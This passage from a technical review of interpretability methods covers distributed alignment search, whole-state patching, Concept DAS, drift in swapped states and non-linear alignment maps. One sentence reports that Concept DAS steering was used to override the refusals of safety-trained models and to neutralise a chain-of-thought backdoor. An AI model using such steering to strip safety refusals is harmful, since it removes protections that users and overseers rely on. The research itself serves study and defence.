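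Patching a site alone would understate its role if the site mattered only in combination with another. Tanyel and Ayvaz also measured what each site adds when they patch it together with one other part of the sentence in the same layer, and used the larger value. DAS still exceeded this stronger reference at 15,998 sites. At 4,300 sites, DAS had a positive effect although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect even in its best combination. These effects were mostly small (median 0.04 T).

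Much of the surplus came from changing where later layers attend. An attention head computes a score for each earlier position and converts the scores into weights that sum to one. If a head gives the verb a weight of 0.001, the verb's score must rise by about 6.9 for the weight to reach one half. If a is the gradient of this score with respect to the verb's state, copying the whole state changes the score by about a · Δ, and swapping along d changes it by about (a · d)(d · Δ). As before, swapping along a learned direction can therefore raise the head's attention to the verb even when copying the whole state would not change the score. The head then copies more information from the verb to the last token.

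To measure this, Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the swaps with all later attention weights fixed at their values from the unaltered base run. In the movie review, the effect at the verb fell from 0.86 T to 0.09 T. Across all sites, fixing these weights removed 58% of the surplus over G, while whole-state patching kept 90% of its effect.

The experiments with different losses show that the target must suit the site. Training with squared error and T as the target still left the learned effect a median of 0.09 T above G, almost as far as cross-entropy did (0.11 T), because T is more than most sites contribute. When Tanyel and Ayvaz used G as the target with the same loss, the learned effect stayed close to G. The loss therefore controls the surplus, but it doesn't validate the directions, since a direction trained to match G will match it whether or not it represents the intended variable.

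A direction can have a larger effect than the whole state without being trained. Outside IOI, the difference of means had 0.88 times the summed whole-state effect and the mean gradient had 0.93 times, but the direction halfway between them had 2.11 times, as we would expect from the geometry.

### CausalGym and the sentiment direction

The scores for whole-state patching change how we should read CausalGym's ranking. Across 29 tasks and nine model sizes, DAS scored above whole-state patching in 251 of 261 cases, while the other methods did so in only 112 of 1,740. Some of the largest gaps are on tasks the models can barely do. On one task, the smallest Pythia model chose correctly between "ever" and "never" only 38% of the time. Whole-state patching scored 0.10 on this task, while DAS scored 5.50, which means DAS multiplied the odds of the source's answer by about 245. Even in the largest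 model, whole-state patching scored 0.32 and DAS scored 4.44 on a task with 52% accuracy.

The selectivity scores, which subtract the effect on arbitrary answers, support the same conclusion. Whole-state patching, which involves no learning, was more selective than DAS in both Pythia-1b (4.29 compared with 3.34) and the largest model (4.36 compared with 2.48).

Tanyel and Ayvaz also found that the released benchmark code mistakenly exchanged the token positions of the base and source inputs, so some swaps used the wrong token on 19 of the 29 tasks. They corrected this and reran those tasks on the five smallest models. The difference of means rose from 0.58–0.78 of the whole-state score to 0.96–0.98, and the probes reached 0.96–1.00. DAS still scored 1.9–3.7 times as much as whole-state patching. The error therefore caused most of the large gap between probes and difference of means on these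 tasks, but it didn't cause the lead of DAS.

The benchmark's conclusions about where information travels are better supported. In Pythia-1b, whole-state patching confirmed the path that DAS had shown for the negation in "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed". But in layers 6 to 8, DAS also found an effect of 1.1–1.4 T at the first word, where whole-state patching gave at most 0.06 T. Fixing attention removed at least 97% of that effect. DAS scores alone would suggest that the network still relies on the first word in those layers.

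The sentiment result is weak evidence that a learned part can change the output more than the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the original code on Pythia-1.4b and obtained 114.7%, but with only a few dozen test prompts, the uncertainty range was 85% to 137%. Scores in seven models ranged from 79% to 199%, and none was reliably above 100% after allowing for the small sample and the choice of the best layer.

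The formula also suggests another way to read the similarity between the sentiment directions, because two directions can be close and still have very different effects when swapped. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.87 between the DAS direction and the difference of means, and they concluded that all their methods had found noisy versions of one direction. A similarity of 0.87 corresponds to an angle of about 30 degrees. If w and Δ were 80 degrees apart, as is typical at the last state, tilting a direction from Δ by 30 degrees towards w would more than triple its effect.

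### What to report beside a learned effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a three-step check for any learned direction:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, including its best combination with one other part of the sentence. At a site that nothing can bypass, this effect is T.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is reliably above one, attribute the surplus to the direction that training chose, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
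3. If whole-state patching has no positive effect but the learned direction does, don't take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the swap with attention fixed. The table shows the results for the movie review, as multiples of T.

| Site | Learned effect | Whole-state effect | Learned effect with attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
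| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Second "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | 0.01 |
| Last state before the output | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |

The learned direction has a larger effect at "cherished" in layer 10 than at "sweet" in layer 8, but copying the whole state has a much larger effect at "sweet". Fixing attention changes nothing at the last state because no attention layers follow it, and the surplus there comes entirely from the geometry.

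Once the direction and the second part of the sentence are chosen, the check takes at most five altered runs per test pair and no gradients. It also complements control tasks and untrained networks, which test a method on a whole task or model but provide little information about any one site.

### Concept DAS

If the loss causes the surplus, an obvious remedy is to change the loss. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering via Distribution Matching and Distributed Interchange Interventions*, with a method called Concept DAS (CDAS). They designed it for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its internal states. They argue that losses borrowed from fine-tuning make steering methods overfit and sometimes produce unnatural text.

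CDAS uses the same swap as DAS but trains it to make the model's output distribution match that of a counterfactual run. In the version Tanyel and Ayvaz tested, the target is the source run's probabilities for every possible next token. The loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only if they are identical. If the source run gives "terrible" a probability of 80%, raising it to 99% now increases the loss. Muratore and Mathis's method also trains towards the network's own probabilities.

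Swaps work in both directions, so the same subspace can strengthen or weaken a concept, and the data determine how far to move the state. On AxBench, a large steering benchmark, CDAS did not always beat methods that train on preferences between outputs, though Bao and colleagues report that it may benefit more from larger models. In two safety case studies, they used it to override the refusals of safety-trained models and to neutralise a chain-of-thought backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger activates), and the models kept their general abilities. These are good steering results, but they don't show that CDAS found the mechanism each model normally uses.

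Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the CDAS loss removes most of the surplus at the last state. The median effect there was 0.91 to 1.06 times T, depending on the model, though individual cases ranged from −0.15 to 1.95. Some variation is unsurprising, because matching whole distributions doesn't determine the average log odds of two particular answers. The effect would equal T exactly if every pair moved the state along the same line, because a swap along that line would copy the entire change.

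CDAS has a more serious limitation at earlier sites. Its target is the output of the complete source run, even if the site contributes only a small part of it. Whole-state patching had no significant positive effect at 4,630 sites, but CDAS still had a positive effect at 3,720 of them, compared with 4,300 for cross-entropy. The effects were smaller, with a median of 0.02 T, and about two thirds of the total again depended on attention. This may not matter for steering a model, but it would mislead someone looking for where the model stores a concept.

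### Limits of the theory and the case for DAS

The additive formula assumes that the output is nearly linear in the state over the distance the swap covers. This approximation works well at the last state of most models. Gemma-2 9B, however, caps its logits, and in 47 of 71 tasks its largest effect exceeded the predicted maximum. Removing the cap eliminated all 47 exceptions.

Inside the network, DAS exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 sites, mostly because of attention. The predicted surplus still had an average rank correlation of 0.62 with the measured one, so it is a rough guide to where the surplus will be large. The account of attention is less predictive because it describes only the first layer that reads a site, while the largest rise in attention often came in a later layer. The comparison with whole-state patching uses measured effects, so it does not depend on these approximations.

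An effect larger than the whole state's doesn't prove that a direction is wrong. The name-position direction that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2's residual stream had such an effect, but the expected heads wrote to it and read from it. Conversely, their disputed direction in the three-unit network has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so the check would not flag it. Tanyel and Ayvaz acknowledge that their comparison measures the size of an effect, not whether a direction represents the variable.

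The sentiment study offers some support for DAS as well. After training on templates, the DAS direction reversed the model's answer on 53.5% of pairs of real movie reviews, compared with 16.8% for logistic regression. However, its logit-difference score was about 1.5 times that of logistic regression on both the templates and the real reviews. We would expect this if DAS had found a similar direction with a stronger effect on the output, so the higher flip rate isn't clear evidence of a better representation.

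Most studies also report accuracy, which stops rising once every answer has changed, however large the effect. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a larger effect can also fix answers that the network would have got wrong. At the last state, the median accuracy per model was 96–100% for cross-entropy DAS, 93–97% for whole-state patching and 86–94% for the squared error. Whole-state patching at this site gives the network's own accuracy on the source inputs. In about half of the cases where the effect of DAS exceeded T, the accuracy of DAS was also significantly higher than that of whole-state patching.

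The best reply concerns the choice of tasks. In all 90 tasks, the counterfactual label is the source's answer, so copying the whole state is a sensible reference. DAS is more useful when the label differs from both inputs' answers, as in the addition example where swapping the carry should give 32. Copying the whole state there would push the model towards the source's answer, 77, so a subspace that isolates the carry should do better than the whole state, and doing so is a sign of success. Cross-entropy still rewards an excessive push on such tasks, but whole-state patching can't show how much of the effect is excessive.

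## Swapped states that the network never produces by itself

When DAS swaps a subspace, it combines part of the network's state on one input with the rest of its state on another. The result may be a state that no input would produce, and its effect on the output may be weak evidence of how the network normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, by Satchel Grant and three colleagues at Stanford, examines when this happens, when it matters and how to reduce it.

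### How two natural states make an unnatural one

Suppose a network's natural states at some site fill a disc of radius r centred on (0, 0). The base state is (0, r) and the source state is (r, 0), so both lie on the rim. Copying the first coordinate from the source into the base gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre, about 41% further out than the rim. The network never produces this state by itself, although it produces each coordinate value separately.

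Grant and colleagues prove that swaps of arbitrary coordinates stay within the range of states the network naturally produces only if that range contains every combination of the values that the separate coordinates take. If the range is also convex (without dents or holes), it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes. A square standing on one corner fails this condition, but rotating the axes by 45 degrees fixes it, so whether swapped states leave the range can depend on the alignment map. Rotation doesn't help with a disc, which has the same shape from every angle. DAS swaps one fixed block of coordinates, so staying within the range only requires every value of that block to occur with every value of the rest.

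Some hypotheses violate even this weaker condition. The units digits 7 and 5, as in 17 + 25, always produce a carry. If a state holds both the digits and the carry, removing only the carry creates a combination that no sum produces.

Whole-state patching avoids the problem at the patched site because it copies a state that the network really produced. But the other token positions still hold states from the base input. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the measured effect of patching one component therefore also includes its interactions with the others.

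### Measuring the drift

Grant and colleagues measured drift for three methods:

- **Mean-difference patching** adds the difference between two average states to the current state. They repeated an earlier experiment on how Llama-3 8B links entities with their attributes.
- **Sparse autoencoders** replace a state with an approximate reconstruction. They compared 2,000 reconstructions from layer 25 of the same model with natural states.
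- **Boundless DAS** swaps a learned subspace. They compared 1,000 swapped states from the price-bracket task with natural ones.

Their main measure was the Earth Mover's Distance (EMD), the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match another set. Two samples of natural states also differ a little, so they subtracted the distance between such samples as a baseline. All three methods produced states further from the natural ones than this baseline. They also found a difference with other measures, including the distance to the nearest natural state, the distance from a flat surface fitted to nearby natural states (local PCA distance), and an estimate of how dense the natural states are in the surrounding region.

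Some studies report much less drift. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that altered states in Gemma 3 had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and lengths within about 10% of theirs. However, natural states from different trials typically had similarities of 0.997 or more with each other, so cosine similarity barely distinguishes between states and is weak evidence of low drift.

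### Drift that later layers ignore

For many claims, drift is harmless if it lies in directions that don't affect the next layer's output. Grant and colleagues illustrate this in their conference slides with a layer whose two outputs have weights (1, −1) and (2, −2). Adding (1, 1) to the state changes neither output, because the two added contributions cancel in each.

Drift can also be harmless in directions that the network does use. Suppose later layers use only the sign of a coordinate b, and b tends to be large when another coordinate, a, is large. Two natural states (a, b) might be (1, 1) and (5, 5). Swapping b from the first into the second gives (5, 1), which may never occur naturally, but b is still positive, so the output stays the same. The swap breaks a correlation that the later layers don't use, so the result still supports a claim about which coordinate holds the variable.

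### Drift that opens a hidden pathway

Grant and colleagues call drift pernicious when it activates a pathway that is silent on natural inputs, or changes behaviour that the experiment doesn't test. The directions that combine a disconnected and a dormant part, from an earlier section, are one way to do this. Mean-difference patching can do it too, as a small network shows. Its state has four coordinates, which feed three hidden units:

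$$\begin{aligned} u_1 &= \max(0,\; 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)\\ u_2 &= \max(0,\; h_2 - 0.5)\\ u_3 &= \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4) \end{aligned}$$

The network answers A if the units' total is positive and B otherwise. Each class has two natural states. The average A state minus the average B state is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The patch adds this vector to a B state to turn it into an A state.

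| State | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of the A states: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

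Both patched states give the answer A, but the first does so only through u₃, which is zero for every natural state. The second does so through u₁, as one of the natural A states does. The experiment looks like a complete success if you look only at the answers. You can't tell from distance alone which state used the hidden pathway either, because both are 0.87 from their nearest natural states.

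Grant and colleagues suggest moving a patched state to the closest mixture of natural A states and checking whether the effect survives. Here, that mixture is the average A state in both cases. Its total is 0, so the check rejects both patches, including the one that used a normal unit. The network can misclassify an average of natural states.

Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a signal c from the surrounding context to show how a swap can change untested behaviour. The scores are now u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃ for A, a constant 0.25 for B, and u₃ + c − 1 for C. With the first patched state, A and B tie at 0.25, the tie goes to A, and C scores c − 0.5. The answer is A when c is below 0.75 and C when it is higher. None of the four natural states gives C until c exceeds 1.25. A researcher who tested only contexts with c = 0 would see the expected answer and miss the change. Testing every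 context is impossible, so they recommend trying swaps in varied contexts and reporting any drift that can affect later layers.

### Why the harm depends on the claim

In the layer with weights (1, −1) and (2, −2), adding (1, 1) to the input changes every product that goes into the outputs, but not the outputs themselves. The drift therefore invalidates a claim about the individual products but not one about the outputs.

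The slides similarly distinguish finding "a" computational pathway that does something from finding "the" pathway that does it. In the four-coordinate network, the patch does turn B into A, which may be all that someone steering the network needs, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network normally recognises class A through u₃.

### Looking for hidden pathways in language models

The harmless–pernicious distinction would be more useful if researchers could apply it automatically. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, tries to automate it by flagging a patched state whose Mahalanobis distance from the natural average (a distance scaled by how much the states vary in each direction) exceeds 2. It calls the drift pernicious if the patch also has at least 10% of the original effect. But this rule would also label drift pernicious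 when it came from swapping a genuine causal variable. The threshold of 2 is also very low for a large state. If natural states follow a normal distribution in 4,096 dimensions, their typical distance from the average is about 64.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested such measures by planting hidden pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways are inactive on every benchmark prompt. Switching them off after an intervention shows whether the new answer depended on them.

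In one task, the model completes "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". Among interventions that gave the expected answer, Liu and Chen tested whether distance could pick out those that relied on a planted pathway. A score of 0.5 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. The distance to the nearest natural state and the local PCA distance both scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so successes through the wrong mechanism tended to be closer to the natural states than genuine ones. A likely reason is that a planted pathway lets a small push change the answer. (The excess effects in the previous section don't require large movements either.)

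When the planted pathways drove units outside their normal range, 81–100% of DAS's successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on them. On subject–verb agreement, where the natural signal is stronger, the figure was at most 7% in GPT-2 small but 47–76% in Qwen2.5-7B. Because the pathways were planted, these percentages don't measure how often trained networks contain such pathways.

Liu and Chen looked for natural examples by rerunning interventions while holding each later MLP neuron within its range on natural inputs that give the same answer. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard methods, including DAS, lost more than a typical natural margin under this restriction. But they found suspicious cases when they barred DAS from both the direction it had first found and the main direction in which states vary. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of DAS's 154 successes on agreement then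 depended on out-of-range activity.

The 0.8% is encouraging, but the check would probably miss a real pathway that used an unusual combination of neurons, each within its own normal range. When a pathway of this kind was planted, the check caught at most 2.6% of the successes that relied on it.

### The counterfactual latent loss

Another approach is to discourage drift during training. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) introduced the counterfactual latent (CL) loss, which trains the alignment to produce a state that the network could have had naturally. Its original purpose was to compare an artificial network with a brain, where researchers may have recordings but no way to make swaps.

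The high-level model determines the target. Suppose the base is (A, B, C, C), the source is (D, D, E, F), and we swap the left equality. The new state should hold "true" for both equalities, so suitable targets are the states that the network produces on inputs such as (G, G, H, H). Grant and colleagues average several of these into one target, $h_{\text{CL}}$, and add a penalty to the DAS loss:

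$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DAS}} + \epsilon\left[\tfrac12\lVert h^{*}-h_{\text{CL}}\rVert^{2} - \tfrac12\,\frac{h^{*}\cdot h_{\text{CL}}}{\lVert h^{*}\rVert\,\lVert h_{\text{CL}}\rVert}\right]$$

Here $h^{*}$ is the swapped state and ε sets the weight of the penalty. The first term in the brackets penalises distance from the target, and the second rewards a swapped state that points in the same direction as the target. The network stays fixed, so the penalty can only favour subspaces whose swaps drift less. If the natural states fill a disc, no rotation removes the drift completely.

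Grant and colleagues first added the penalty to Boundless DAS on the price-bracket task, using a 7-billion-parameter model. Few prompts in the dataset had the exact variable values needed, so they generated a matching prompt for each swap. With small values of ε, EMD fell while IIA stayed the same or rose slightly. Some of the drift in ordinary Boundless DAS was therefore avoidable, because other subspaces worked just as well and produced less drift.

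They then changed the penalty to compare $h^{*}$ and $h_{\text{CL}}$ only within each causal variable's subspace, so that it doesn't constrain unrelated content. They tested it on artificial 18-dimensional states. Two dimensions placed ten classes on a two-by-five grid, and the other 16 were noise. They trained a small network to classify these states, then trained one alignment on the network's output and another on the CL loss alone.

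| Training loss | EMD in the two causal dimensions | IIA on held-out classes |
|---|---|---|
| Network's output | 0.032 | 99.7% |
| CL loss only | 0.007 | 99.9% |

The IIA in the second row is good evidence for the alignment, because training never rewarded the alignment for changing the output. However, the task suits the method because, on a grid, every value of one variable occurs with every value of the other. Suitable targets therefore always exist, and swaps can stay close to states the network produces by itself.

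For a harder test, they made one group of four closely spaced classes and another of four widely spaced ones. They trained a separate network and alignment on each group, then tested each alignment on the other group. Training with the CL loss gave a higher IIA than training on the output. Across 30 runs, each additional 0.1 of EMD was associated with an IIA about 3.4 points lower on the unfamiliar group, and drift accounted for 73% of the variation. The runs used different losses, which could have affected both drift and transfer, so this doesn't prove that drift caused the poorer transfer.

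The CL loss reduces all drift along the causal dimensions, whether or not it is harmful, and Grant and colleagues stress that less drift doesn't rule out hidden pathways. Liu and Chen's results make this a serious limitation, because the successes that used planted pathways were often the closest to natural states. The averaged target can also be unnatural, as the average A state was in the four-coordinate network. The improvement on unfamiliar inputs has been shown only on simple synthetic tasks.

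Liu and Chen instead tried penalising unnatural activity in later layers, where a hidden pathway would be detectable. For DAS on GPT-2 small's pronoun task, the penalty cut the share of successes that relied on out-of-range planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%. The success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they prevented DAS from using the genuine subspace, at least 92% of its remaining successes used a planted pathway despite the penalty.

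### The case for unnatural states

Wu and colleagues are less worried because they would treat a confirmed dormant pathway as a discovery about the network. Christopher Potts co-wrote both their reply to Makelov and colleagues and, with Grant, the later study of drift.

The reply also says that interchange interventions stay within the natural range "by construction". The disc is a counterexample, and so is the three-unit network that both sides discuss. In that network, swapping the disputed direction gives a state that no input produces, but so does swapping h₃, the unit that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine. So an unnatural state is not enough to reject an alignment.

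Some hypotheses can't be tested without unnatural states. If the digits 7 and 5 always come with a carry, ordinary inputs can't show whether later layers read the carry or recompute it from the digits. Distinguishing the two requires a state that holds those digits without the carry, which a swap can create. The researcher still has to check that the later layers process this state in their usual way.

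## How powerful the alignment map may be before the test becomes empty

Standard DAS can only rotate a network's state, so it will miss a variable that the network stores along a curve. A more flexible alignment map could find such a variable, but it might also produce the predicted outputs no matter what the network computes. We can see how much the map contributes by running DAS on a network that has learned nothing.

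### DAS on untrained networks

Geiger and colleagues included this control in the original DAS paper. They froze networks with random weights, which got hierarchical equality right only half the time, and trained a rotation on them as usual. The input was always 16 numbers, four for each object, but the size of the hidden layers varied. Training the rotation could not raise the IIA in small networks, but it did once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input.

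They had expected this, because a larger random layer gives DAS more random structure to search. They conclude that DAS "cannot construct entirely new behaviors from random structure", which is fair for the small networks but too strong for the large ones. Each neuron in a random layer computes some non-linear function of the input. A wide enough layer therefore probably contains neurons that a rotation can combine to approximate many functions, including whether w = x. The rotation also becomes more flexible as the state grows, from 120 adjustable numbers for 16 neurons to about 8.4 million for 4,096.

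Restricting the alignment map to be linear therefore reduces the risk of an empty test but does not remove it. DAS also found a working direction in the random MLP that Makelov and colleagues added to GPT-2 small, and the control tasks in CausalGym showed a similar problem.

### A map for every algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, by Denis Sutter and three colleagues in Zürich and Lausanne, removes the linear restriction altogether. It proves that if an algorithm and a network solve the same task, some invertible map aligns them perfectly under interchange interventions. The proof needs five assumptions:

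1. The inputs are countable, meaning that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on.
2. Different inputs produce different states at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has at least one state that makes the network give it.
4. The network has room to assign each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

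These assumptions exclude few of the networks that people study. Texts and digital images satisfy the first because they are countable. On the second, Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely give different inputs different states, if we ignore rounding. Other networks can in principle give two inputs the same state, but they found no such pair among 1.28 million inputs to the network they trained on hierarchical equality. Repeating the check with ten random seeds gave the same result. The third assumption can fail in a language model whose last matrix prevents some token from ever scoring highest, but this seems rare in practice.

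The idea of the proof is easiest to follow for one variable at one layer. Suppose the task has 81 possible inputs, and we number them.

1. Give the state that input 3 produces the new coordinates (3, 3), the state that input 7 produces the coordinates (7, 7), and so on. Each coordinate now identifies the whole input by itself.
2. Take input 3 as the base and input 7 as the source, and copy the first coordinate across. The result is (7, 3).
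3. No input produces (7, 3), so we can choose which state these coordinates stand for. The two numbers identify the source and the base, so we can also work out the counterfactual label.
4. Pick an unused state from which the remaining layers output that label, and let (7, 3) stand for it.
5. Do the same for all 6,480 ordered pairs of different inputs.

With infinitely many inputs, step 1 still works because there are more real numbers than inputs. Step 4 works because a network's output changes smoothly, so if one state gives the label, all states close enough to it do too. That leaves enough states for every mixed pair to have its own. The full proof repeats the construction layer by layer and uses the leftover neuron to keep track of earlier variables.

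A map built this way is a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. The network only has to give different inputs different internal states and have at least one state that produces each answer. A rotation can't serve as such a table because it is linear, so where it sends a few independent states determines where it sends every linear combination of them.

The proof needs its fifth assumption, that the network solves the task, only for runs without a swap. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) counts only runs with a swap, so a powerful map can score well even on a network that fails the task.

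### A circuit that never uses the variable

The map can be less contrived than a lookup table. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a small circuit for hierarchical equality that computes two bits from the four objects. The first bit records whether the left pair matches, but the rest of the circuit doesn't use it. The second bit is the final answer, which the circuit computes directly from all four objects and copies to the output.

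A map can keep the first bit and replace the second with a bit that records whether the two original bits are equal. This new bit always shows whether the right-hand pair is equal. Suppose the base is (A, A, B, C), the source is (D, E, F, F), and we swap the left equality.

| State | Circuit's bits (left, answer) | Mapped bits (left, right) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | False |
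| Source | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | False |
| Base after the swap | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | True |

The algorithm also gives "true", since both equalities are now false. The same swap gives the right label for every pair of inputs, so the IIA is 100%. Yet the circuit never compares a left equality with a right one. The map makes that comparison when it translates the swapped bits back.

Restricting the alignment map to a rotation would have revealed this. If each equality holds half the time, independently, then swapping along the best single direction in the plane of the two bits gives the right output on 62.5% of pairs, compared with 50% for a swap that has no effect.

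### What gradient descent finds

The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that it can be found. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained reversible networks as non-linear maps, using DAS's usual loss. Each layer splits the state into two halves, adds a learned non-linear function of one half to the other, then does the same with the halves swapped. Subtracting the same amounts in reverse order recovers the original state exactly. Adding layers or neurons makes the map more powerful.

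The hierarchical equality experiment used a network with three layers of 16 neurons. A linear map found the two equalities in the first layer but not in the third, while a ten-layer reversible map found them in every layer. The most powerful maps also reached an IIA of over 80% for both equalities in an untrained network.

The untrained network's result can't come from memorising particular objects, because each test input consists of new random vectors. More likely, the random layer preserves the four objects, and the alignment map and its inverse do the remaining computation. The map can compute the equalities, and its inverse can compare those equalities, as in the circuit above.

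No kind of map worked for the hypothesis about the identity of the first object, where the IIA stayed at about 50% even in the trained network. Sutter and colleagues traced this failure to the map's limited capacity. On its own training examples, the map never exceeded 55% when there were 1.28 million of them, but it exceeded 99% when there were only 1,000.

The distances between states may explain why this hypothesis is harder. In the third layer, the distance between the closest pair of inputs with different equalities was about 45 times the distance between the closest pair with the same two equalities. In the raw inputs, the ratio was less than 2. The trained network's states still differ for different objects, but only by tiny amounts that are hard to use with a map of moderate size.

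For IOI, the causal variable was the name position. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, swapped half of the state at a middle layer, and counted only the two names as possible answers. Non-linear maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. The maps also aligned it with the fully trained 31M and 70M models, which never learn the task, though less accurately. Sutter and colleagues suspect that these small models' states bunch together late in training, making the information harder to reach.

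In the 410M model, IIA depends on the power of the map. The model begins to learn IOI at about training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gives near-perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. A four-layer map does almost as well, apart from a dip at step 1,000. Maps with one or two layers reach perfect IIA only as training proceeds. The linear map's IIA follows the model's own accuracy and comes close to perfect only at the end.

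A good map was sometimes hard to find. The IIA often stayed low for thousands of steps and then jumped. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on five versions of the 410M model trained from different random seeds, and found no alignment for one version that had learned the task. They attribute this failure mainly to poor training of the map.

### The dilemma and its precedent

These results create what the study calls the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores non-linearly, but if they allow any map, every hypothesis passes. Between these extremes, a more powerful map gives a higher IIA, and the theory of causal abstraction provides no rule for how powerful the map should be.

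The same problem arose earlier with probes. A simple probe might miss information in a state, while a powerful one might learn the task itself. Researchers proposed several remedies, but none settled the dispute over how powerful a probe should be. Some gave the probe arbitrary labels to see how much it could memorise, which is the idea behind CausalGym's control tasks. Others plotted the probe's accuracy against its complexity, or measured how many bits it takes to describe the labels with the probe's help, so that a complicated probe loses some of its advantage.

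Interchange interventions seemed to avoid the question of whether a result reflects the network or something the test itself learned. DAS raises that question again because it learns its alignment map from data. Earlier interchange interventions, which swapped groups of neurons, avoided it only by assuming that variables are stored in separate neurons.

The probing remedies still help somewhat here. A single IIA from an eight-layer map would not distinguish the trained 410M model from the untrained one, but the two models differ in the simplest map that works. Reporting IIA for a range of maps, on both a trained and an untrained network, therefore gives more evidence than one score, but we still don't know how simple a map must be before we should believe the result.

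### Testing whether the map generalises

Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as extreme overfitting. It has to contain an entry for every pair of inputs, and a map learned from some inputs is not guaranteed to work on others. One remedy is to test the map on inputs that differ from its training data.

In the main experiment on indirect object identification (IOI), no test sentence appeared in training, but the same names could appear in both. When training and testing used separate sets of names, even complex maps could no longer align the algorithm with the untrained 410M model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear map scored reasonably high. The earlier maps for the untrained model had apparently learned how to handle particular names.

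This is encouraging, but it worked less well for hierarchical equality, where maps on the untrained network reached over 80% on objects that weren't in their training data. The inputs may explain the difference. Objects in hierarchical equality come from a continuous range, so a million examples leave few gaps, while an untrained language model's vectors for two names are unrelated, so learning about one reveals little about the other.

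Excluding networks that fail the task would not solve the problem either. In the third layer of the *trained* hierarchical equality network, the non-linear map finds both equalities and works on new objects, but a linear map fails. The non-linear map may therefore be recovering the equalities from traces that the network no longer uses.

### What a legitimate map may do

Philosophers debated a similar problem long before DAS. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if implementing a computation only requires some mapping from physical states to computational ones, the requirement is trivial. David Chalmers, who discussed whether a rock implements every simple automaton, replied that the system's parts must also stand in the right causal relations. Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the new theorem as a stronger triviality argument because it applies even to definitions that require matching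 causal structure, as long as we can redescribe the parts however we like.

They accept the conclusion and keep the definition. On their view, a network implements an algorithm relative to a chosen class of maps. If the class is unrestricted, the claim is weak but still true. It guarantees that for every change to the algorithm's variables, some operation on the network has the corresponding effect, which may be enough for someone who only wants to control the network.

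We rarely want to understand only the inputs we have already tested, so an explanation has to let us predict what will happen on new ones, which a map that merely lists known cases cannot do. Suppose a child sees two shapes and two faces, and can say whether both pairs match or neither does, as opposed to only one. If we explain this by saying that the child checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two answers, we expect the child to succeed when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, we conclude that the explanation was wrong or too broad.

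Geiger, Harding and Icard think a map is more likely to support predictions of this kind if it picks out parts that the network uses. They cite evidence that variables located with linear maps help predict how a model handles variants of a task, such as a price-bracket question in Turkish lira instead of dollars. They don't conclude that maps must always be linear. The right restriction may differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks.

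They also note that the maps guaranteed by the theorem were hard to learn. This is true for the identity of the first object, but ordinary gradient descent could learn the maps for the two equalities and for IOI. The difficulty of learning therefore does not reliably keep the test from becoming empty.

The definition of an intervention matters too. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* reports that Wu and colleagues, and Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) in *What Is Causal about Causal Models and Representations?*, argue that the alleged interpretability illusions depend on the definition of causality. In the two-bit circuit, swapping the left equality through the map also rewrites the answer bit, which the circuit computes separately. This swap counts as an intervention on the left equality if any operation with the right effects counts, but not if an intervention may change only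 the part that stores the variable.

### The case for linear maps

One reason to expect linear coding is that a transformer's attention heads and MLPs read the residual stream through matrices, so later layers can easily use a variable that has its own direction. Geiger and colleagues similarly argue in the original DAS paper that non-linear maps are unlikely to be necessary because the connections within networks are linear. Neuroscientists often use the same rule of thumb, although some consider arbitrary linear maps too permissive and others consider them too restrictive.

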